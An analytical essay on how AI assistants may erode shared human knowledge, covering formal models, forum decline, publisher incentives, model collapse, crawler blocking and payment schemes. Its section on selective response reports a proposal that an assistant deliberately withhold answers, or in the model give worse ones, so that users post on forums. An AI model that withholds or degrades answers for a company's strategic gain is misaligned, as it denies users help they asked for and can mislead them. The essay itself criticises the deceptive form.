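The assistant in the model gives advice about the person's own case, so it replaces the effort that used to produce general knowledge as a by-product. General knowledge shrinks unless people keep adding to it, because the world keeps changing (the library gets new versions).

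The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. We rename some symbols to avoid confusion with our own. X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case, e is effort, and A is the precision of the assistant's advice. Then:

Y = P + b·e + A

1/X (next period) = 1/(X + N·e) + D

P is what people know about their own case at the start, and b is how much they learn about it through effort. N is how much everyone's effort adds to general knowledge, and it depends on how well people pool what they learn. D is how much the world changes each period.

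Suppose X is 4, people's effort adds 1 to it, and D is 0.05. Then 1/X becomes 1/5 + 0.05, or 0.25, and X stays at 4. If people's effort adds only 0.5, X falls to 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.9.

We use the simplest version of the model, in which a decision succeeds only if the person gets both parts right. The chance of that is G(X)·G(Y), where G converts precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. People weigh this chance against the cost of effort, and their best choice is:

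e = [b·G(X)·g(Y)]^ε

g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve a person's chance of being right about their own case. The elasticity ε is how strongly effort responds to its reward. If ε is 5, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 41%. A better assistant raises Y, so extra precision is worth less and effort falls. General knowledge then shrinks, which lowers G(X) and reduces effort further.

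### How a better assistant can leave people worse off

We solved these equations for an invented case with ε = 5, P = 1, b = 5, N = 8 and D = 0.05. The table shows the levels at which the model settles in the long run. It describes each assistant by how often people would be right about their own case if they made no effort. Net benefit is the value of successful decisions minus the cost of effort, on a scale where success every time at no cost scores 100.

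| Right about own case with no effort | Right about the general part | Right about own case | Right about both | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no assistant) | 95% | 80% | 76% | 69 |
| 76% | 92% | 81% | 75% | 71 |
| 82% | 80% | 83% | 67% | 66 |
| 84% | 0% | 84% | 0% | 0 |

The weakest assistant leaves people slightly better off because it saves them effort, but their decisions get slightly worse. Even this assistant therefore fails the standard of no more uncorrected error than before. The next one makes people worse off overall. The best one eventually leaves them with excellent advice about their own case but no general knowledge to apply it with, an outcome Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

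When people first start using the best assistant, they get both parts right 81% of the time, up from 76%, because they still have the general knowledge that earlier effort built up. A test in that period would show the improvement but not reveal the problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a low stock of knowledge, X, keeps shrinking by itself only if ε is greater than 4. When X is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), which shrinks faster than X² if ε is above 4. When ε is above 4 and the assistant is moderately accurate, a community ends up with plenty of knowledge or none, depending on how much it had to begin with. If the assistant's accuracy is above a threshold (just under 84% in our example), the community ends up with none, however much it had to begin with.

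If ε is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge settles at a positive level of it. But that level falls as the assistant becomes more accurate. Under a mild condition, the net benefit still peaks at a limited accuracy, because each improvement in the advice helps less than the one before and each loss of general knowledge hurts more.

### Whether the model describes real people

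Nobody has measured ε. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this their central criticism in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and they expect its value to differ between fields. Licenses, legal liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet formula has no such reason.

One proposal is to compare teams that get assistants at different times and count what each team contributes in public. Researchers would have to separate people who contribute less from people who stop entirely, and check whether discussion has just moved to private channels. Even then, they would be measuring how public contributions respond to adoption, which isn't quite ε. The 25% fall in posting on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release has the same limitation. It shows that people contributed less to one forum,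 but it doesn't show whether they are near the level at which knowledge collapses.

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold as a counterexample, since its predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. An assistant could also help an engineer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that each hour of effort adds more to the shared stock of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which AI supplies some general knowledge every period. The stock then never reaches zero, but it still falls as the assistant's personal advice improves.

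This objection matters more in some subjects than in others. AI can produce new general knowledge most easily where a computer can check the result, as in formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. It is harder to find out whether a new drug interferes with aspirin, because somebody has to give people both and measure what happens.

People may also spend the time they save on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which staff with AI worked faster, and say that if people systematically put the saved time into work that others can learn from, the central mechanism fails. The studies measured productivity, so they don't show whether people do this. On Stack Overflow, the share of advanced questions rose, but we estimated earlier that their number fell by 86%. This is evidence that programmers aren't putting the saved time into harder questions on that site,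 though they may be discussing hard problems elsewhere.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model learns for the same reason. Real communities include older experts who pass on knowledge for the sake of apprentices or their own reputation. An assistant doesn't remove these motives, so these experts would keep adding to general knowledge after everyone else stopped.

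Even a small contribution of this kind helps a lot. In our example, suppose experts add a tenth as much per period as everyone's effort added before the assistant. With the best assistant, people then end up right about both parts 70% of the time instead of never. But experts may not contribute as steadily as Robbins assumes, since Ching found that high-reputation contributors are withdrawing.

These objections make total collapse unlikely, but they don't rule out a large loss. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the model's most distinctive prediction is that assistants' own advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. So far, assistants have mostly improved, as Google's AI Overviews did between the two rounds of Oumi's test. The prediction could still come true later, because an assistant can draw on old answers for years.

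### Limiting accuracy or pooling knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the precision of AI advice. A regulator would first block all personal advice until people had rebuilt general knowledge, then allow it with a permanent cap on its precision. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that other policies that reduce reliance on AI might also work.

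No developer wants to make its product worse to meet the cap, and Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could agree on a limit or verify that companies kept to it. The cap also conflicts with a ceiling based on harm. A hospital that accepts at most one uncorrected error per 1,000 doses can't use an assistant that a regulator requires to be vague about doses. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that rules for particular professions would be more realistic than a general cap.

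In the model, better pooling of human knowledge helps at every level of accuracy. If we double N in our example and keep the best assistant, people end up right about both parts 70% of the time, the same as with the experts' contribution. People could pool knowledge through forums that strangers can search, open code repositories, or professional bodies that publish what their members learn. Unlike the cap, pooling doesn't require anyone to withhold good advice.

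Pooling has diminishing returns, however. When N is large, each doubling of N raises the collapse threshold by about the same amount of precision, so assistants that keep improving could overtake it. Pooling through an AI can also cause problems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In this model, the system can reliably improve learning only if it updates slowly enough, and replacing several specialized systems with one global system makes people learn less about at least one subject.

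### When an assistant competes with a forum

A forum can decline even if the people who remain are as willing to help as ever. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) model a forum that becomes more useful as more people use it and an assistant that becomes less useful the longer it goes without training on new material. The title refers to the finding that adding a road can make everyone's journey slower.

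In their main example, a freshly trained assistant is worth 3 to each user, and its value roughly halves every round. The forum is worth 1 to each user if everybody uses it and less if some people leave. Suppose the company trains the assistant only once and everybody starts by using it. Each user gets 3 in the first round, about 1.4 in the second and 0.64 in the third. By then they would all be better off on a full forum, but nobody gains much by returning to an empty one. After seven rounds, they have received less in total than if the assistant had never existed.

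The company can train more often. In this example, it profits most by training in seven of the 20 rounds, which leaves users better off than they would be with only the forum. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off. Today's assistants can search the web between training runs, so they go out of date more slowly than in the model, but they can't find an answer that nobody has written.

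*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) asks whether an assistant should hold back some answers on new topics so that people ask on a forum instead and create material it can learn from. The paper compares an assistant that always answers with one that stays silent for the first four of ten rounds. By our calculation from their formulas, the assistant that waited is 70% accurate when it starts answering in the fifth round, compared with 59% for the one that always answered. Over all ten rounds, holding back raises the company's revenue by about 5% and users' welfare by about 8%.

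Here the assistant declines to answer so that better answers will be available later, not because its answer may be wrong. In the model, declining and deliberately giving a worse answer are equivalent. They are very different for users, who may believe a deliberately bad answer. Only an open refusal that points to a forum would be acceptable under the standards we have used.

Holding back works in the example because everyone who gets no answer posts on the forum, and the forum is as good as ever. Neither assumption is safe for Stack Overflow, which received fewer than 1,000 questions in September 2026. Holding back is also risky for a company with competitors, since its users could ask another assistant.

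*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that an AI company send a forum questions that its assistant handles badly. In each round, the company sends a short list, the forum publishes the questions that suit its community, and both sides learn from the response. The company doesn't have to reveal all its weak points, and the forum keeps control of what appears. Neither side pays the other, because volunteers may leave if they feel that somebody else is profiting from their unpaid work.

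The researchers simulated this with real Stack Exchange questions and three small open models. They found that the questions most useful to a model were often not the ones that attracted the most readers. Even so, the AI side got 51% to 63% of the benefit estimated for full cooperation, and the forum side got 58% to 70%.

Those percentages depend on rough measures of benefit. The researchers judged a question's value to the model by how poorly the model predicted the question's opening words, and its value to the forum by page views. Neither measure shows that anyone would write a correct answer. The proposal still seems more promising than holding back answers, because users wouldn't have to wait and the public answers would help people who don't use that assistant. Before publishing users' questions, companies would need to get permission or remove private details.

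Under both schemes, an assistant that learns from a forum's answers becomes more accurate but also picks up the forum's mistakes, so the forum becomes a weaker check on it.

### When publishers supply less to the assistant

Professional publishers can respond to an assistant by changing what they write. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models publishers who divide limited space between information everyone values, such as whether a product is safe, and information for readers with particular tastes. Publishers offer the first kind partly to attract readers outside their usual audience. A reliable assistant takes those readers away, so publishers write more for the loyal readers they have left.

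This effect may be small. If readers value both kinds of information equally and there are four publishers, Liu and Zhu's formula implies that, without an assistant, publishers give 55% of their emphasis to broadly useful information. As the assistant improves, that share falls toward 50% but never below it. With two publishers, the share could fall from 71% toward 50%.

In an extension, the assistant's reliability depends on how much broadly useful information publishers supply. This gives publishers another reason to supply less, because good general reporting also improves the assistant they compete with. They may cut back even before any readers leave, if the assistant's existence forces them to lower prices. Each publisher's influence on the assistant is divided by the number of publishers, so one among hundreds has little to gain from cutting back. The risk of cutbacks is greater for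 a subject that only two or three sites cover well.

Liu and Zhu cite figures from the software company Piano, whose publisher clients lost 36% of their search traffic in 2025 but only 9% of their total audience. These figures are consistent with the idea that casual readers leave first. They don't show that publishers now publish less material of general use, or that they do so to weaken assistants.

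### Training on text that AI wrote

If people write less, developers may have to train more on AI-written text. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses the rarer parts of what it learned from people. Researchers call this model collapse. It differs from knowledge collapse, which comes from people making less effort and could happen even if no model trained on AI text.

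Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, work out what could happen if AI gets worse as more people use it. In one of their examples, two people share the benefit of joint work. Each person's welfare is their share of the benefit minus 2 if they do their part themselves, or minus 1.5 if they use AI. By our calculation, half the population ends up using AI, and average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25. At that point, people do equally well with or without AI, so nobody gains from using it, but everyone sometimes gets a partner whose AI work is worse. If AI gets only slightly worse with use, everyone adopts it and welfare rises to 2.6.

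Baumann and colleagues assume this decline rather than measure it, and much depends on whether developers keep human text in the training data. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in which developers used human text alongside AI rephrasings of it, which mainly made training more efficient. Training only on model-written text could make performance worse. Mixing in human data therefore limits the damage, but that data won't cover next year's software unless somebody writes about it.

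### Blocking crawlers

Publishers can block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The traditional method is a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can enforce a block.

Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced in July that site owners could set separate rules for search, training and agents. Cloudflare (2026) defines agents as automated activity on a person's behalf in real time, including an assistant fetching a page to answer a question. From September 15, 2026, new domains would by default block training and agents on pages with ads and allow search. Owners can choose different settings.

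Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, which could have forced publishers to choose between blocking AI and appearing in search. Cloudflare's earlier *Block AI Bots* warned that blocking training would stop these crawlers too. But on September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honor the refusal, while Bing's support for it through robots.txt was still pending.

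Two weeks earlier, McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, had predicted that up to 30% of the world's top sites would disappear from AI Overviews on that date. The final terms make this very unlikely, since Google's crawler can still visit sites for search and the July defaults covered only new domains. Their broader argument doesn't depend on the date. Sites that spread misinformation are far less likely to block AI crawlers, so as good sites block the crawlers, assistants have to rely more on bad ones.

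A block on agents may affect answers sooner than a block on training, because an assistant that can't open a page when someone asks a question has to answer from memory or from another page. Official sources such as the NHS and the FDA carry no ads, so the default leaves them open. The default matters more for subjects covered mainly by ad-funded sites, such as product reviews.

Blocking does have one benefit for people who check an assistant's answers, because an assistant that can't read a site can't copy its mistakes, and the site becomes a more independent check. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions with a 3% error rate, and the best pages for 300 of them are on sites that then block it, raising its error rate on those 300 to 12%. Suppose also that the sites used to repeat half of the assistant's errors and now repeat none, and that people who check against these sites catch 80%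 of the errors the sites don't repeat.

| | Sites allow the assistant | Sites block it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 57 |
| Catch rate | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Uncorrected errors if people check 10% of answers | 29 | 52 |
| Uncorrected errors if people check every answer | 18 | 11 |

In this example, blocking leaves people better informed only if they check more than about 80% of answers. The click records described earlier suggest that people check 10% or less of AI Overviews. A publisher may still be right to block, because the extra errors don't harm it and it needs visitors to pay its writers. But blocking may not bring those visitors back. McKay and Spina report that AI Overviews are less likely to link to sites that block AI crawlers, even when the Overviews can still use the content.

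### Paying for sources

If AI companies paid for what they use, publishers would have less reason to block them. But when companies pay per crawl, they can pay for a page once and use it a thousand times. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is switching to payment by use. Under this system, publishers earn money when their content shapes an AI answer, according to Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026). McKay and Spina say earlier schemes for charging crawlers haven't caught on.

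Paying publishers by use could reverse the incentive in Liu and Zhu's extension, since a publisher would earn more by supplying information that improves the assistant. It would do less to support pages that people need rarely but urgently, such as a warning about an uncommon drug. It could also reward people who mass-produce pages for assistants to cite, so the payer would have to check quality as well as count uses.

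Licensing deals pay the owner of a collection, who may not have written it. Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, but volunteers write the site's answers. In the knowledge-collapse model, people contribute less because the reward for their own effort falls. Paying the company doesn't change that unless it uses the money to make people want to contribute. Fono and colleagues' warning about volunteers suggests that a badly handled deal could drive them away.

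Regulators could require search companies to let publishers refuse to appear in AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results. The right to refuse training doesn't achieve this, because a company can use a page to write an answer without training on it. The rule would give publishers more leverage to ask for payment. But if publishers mostly used the rule to refuse, readers who don't check would get worse answers, as in the table above.

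Neither blocking nor licensing suits Wikipedia well, because it has no ads and anyone may reuse its articles. Donations and grants can pay for servers and software, but volunteers write the articles. Our example with the experts suggests spending money where volunteers are scarcest and the facts change fastest. A health agency could pay pharmacists to keep the articles on medicines up to date. The pharmacists would work from trial reports and official warnings rather than an assistant's answers, to keep the articles independent of assistants.
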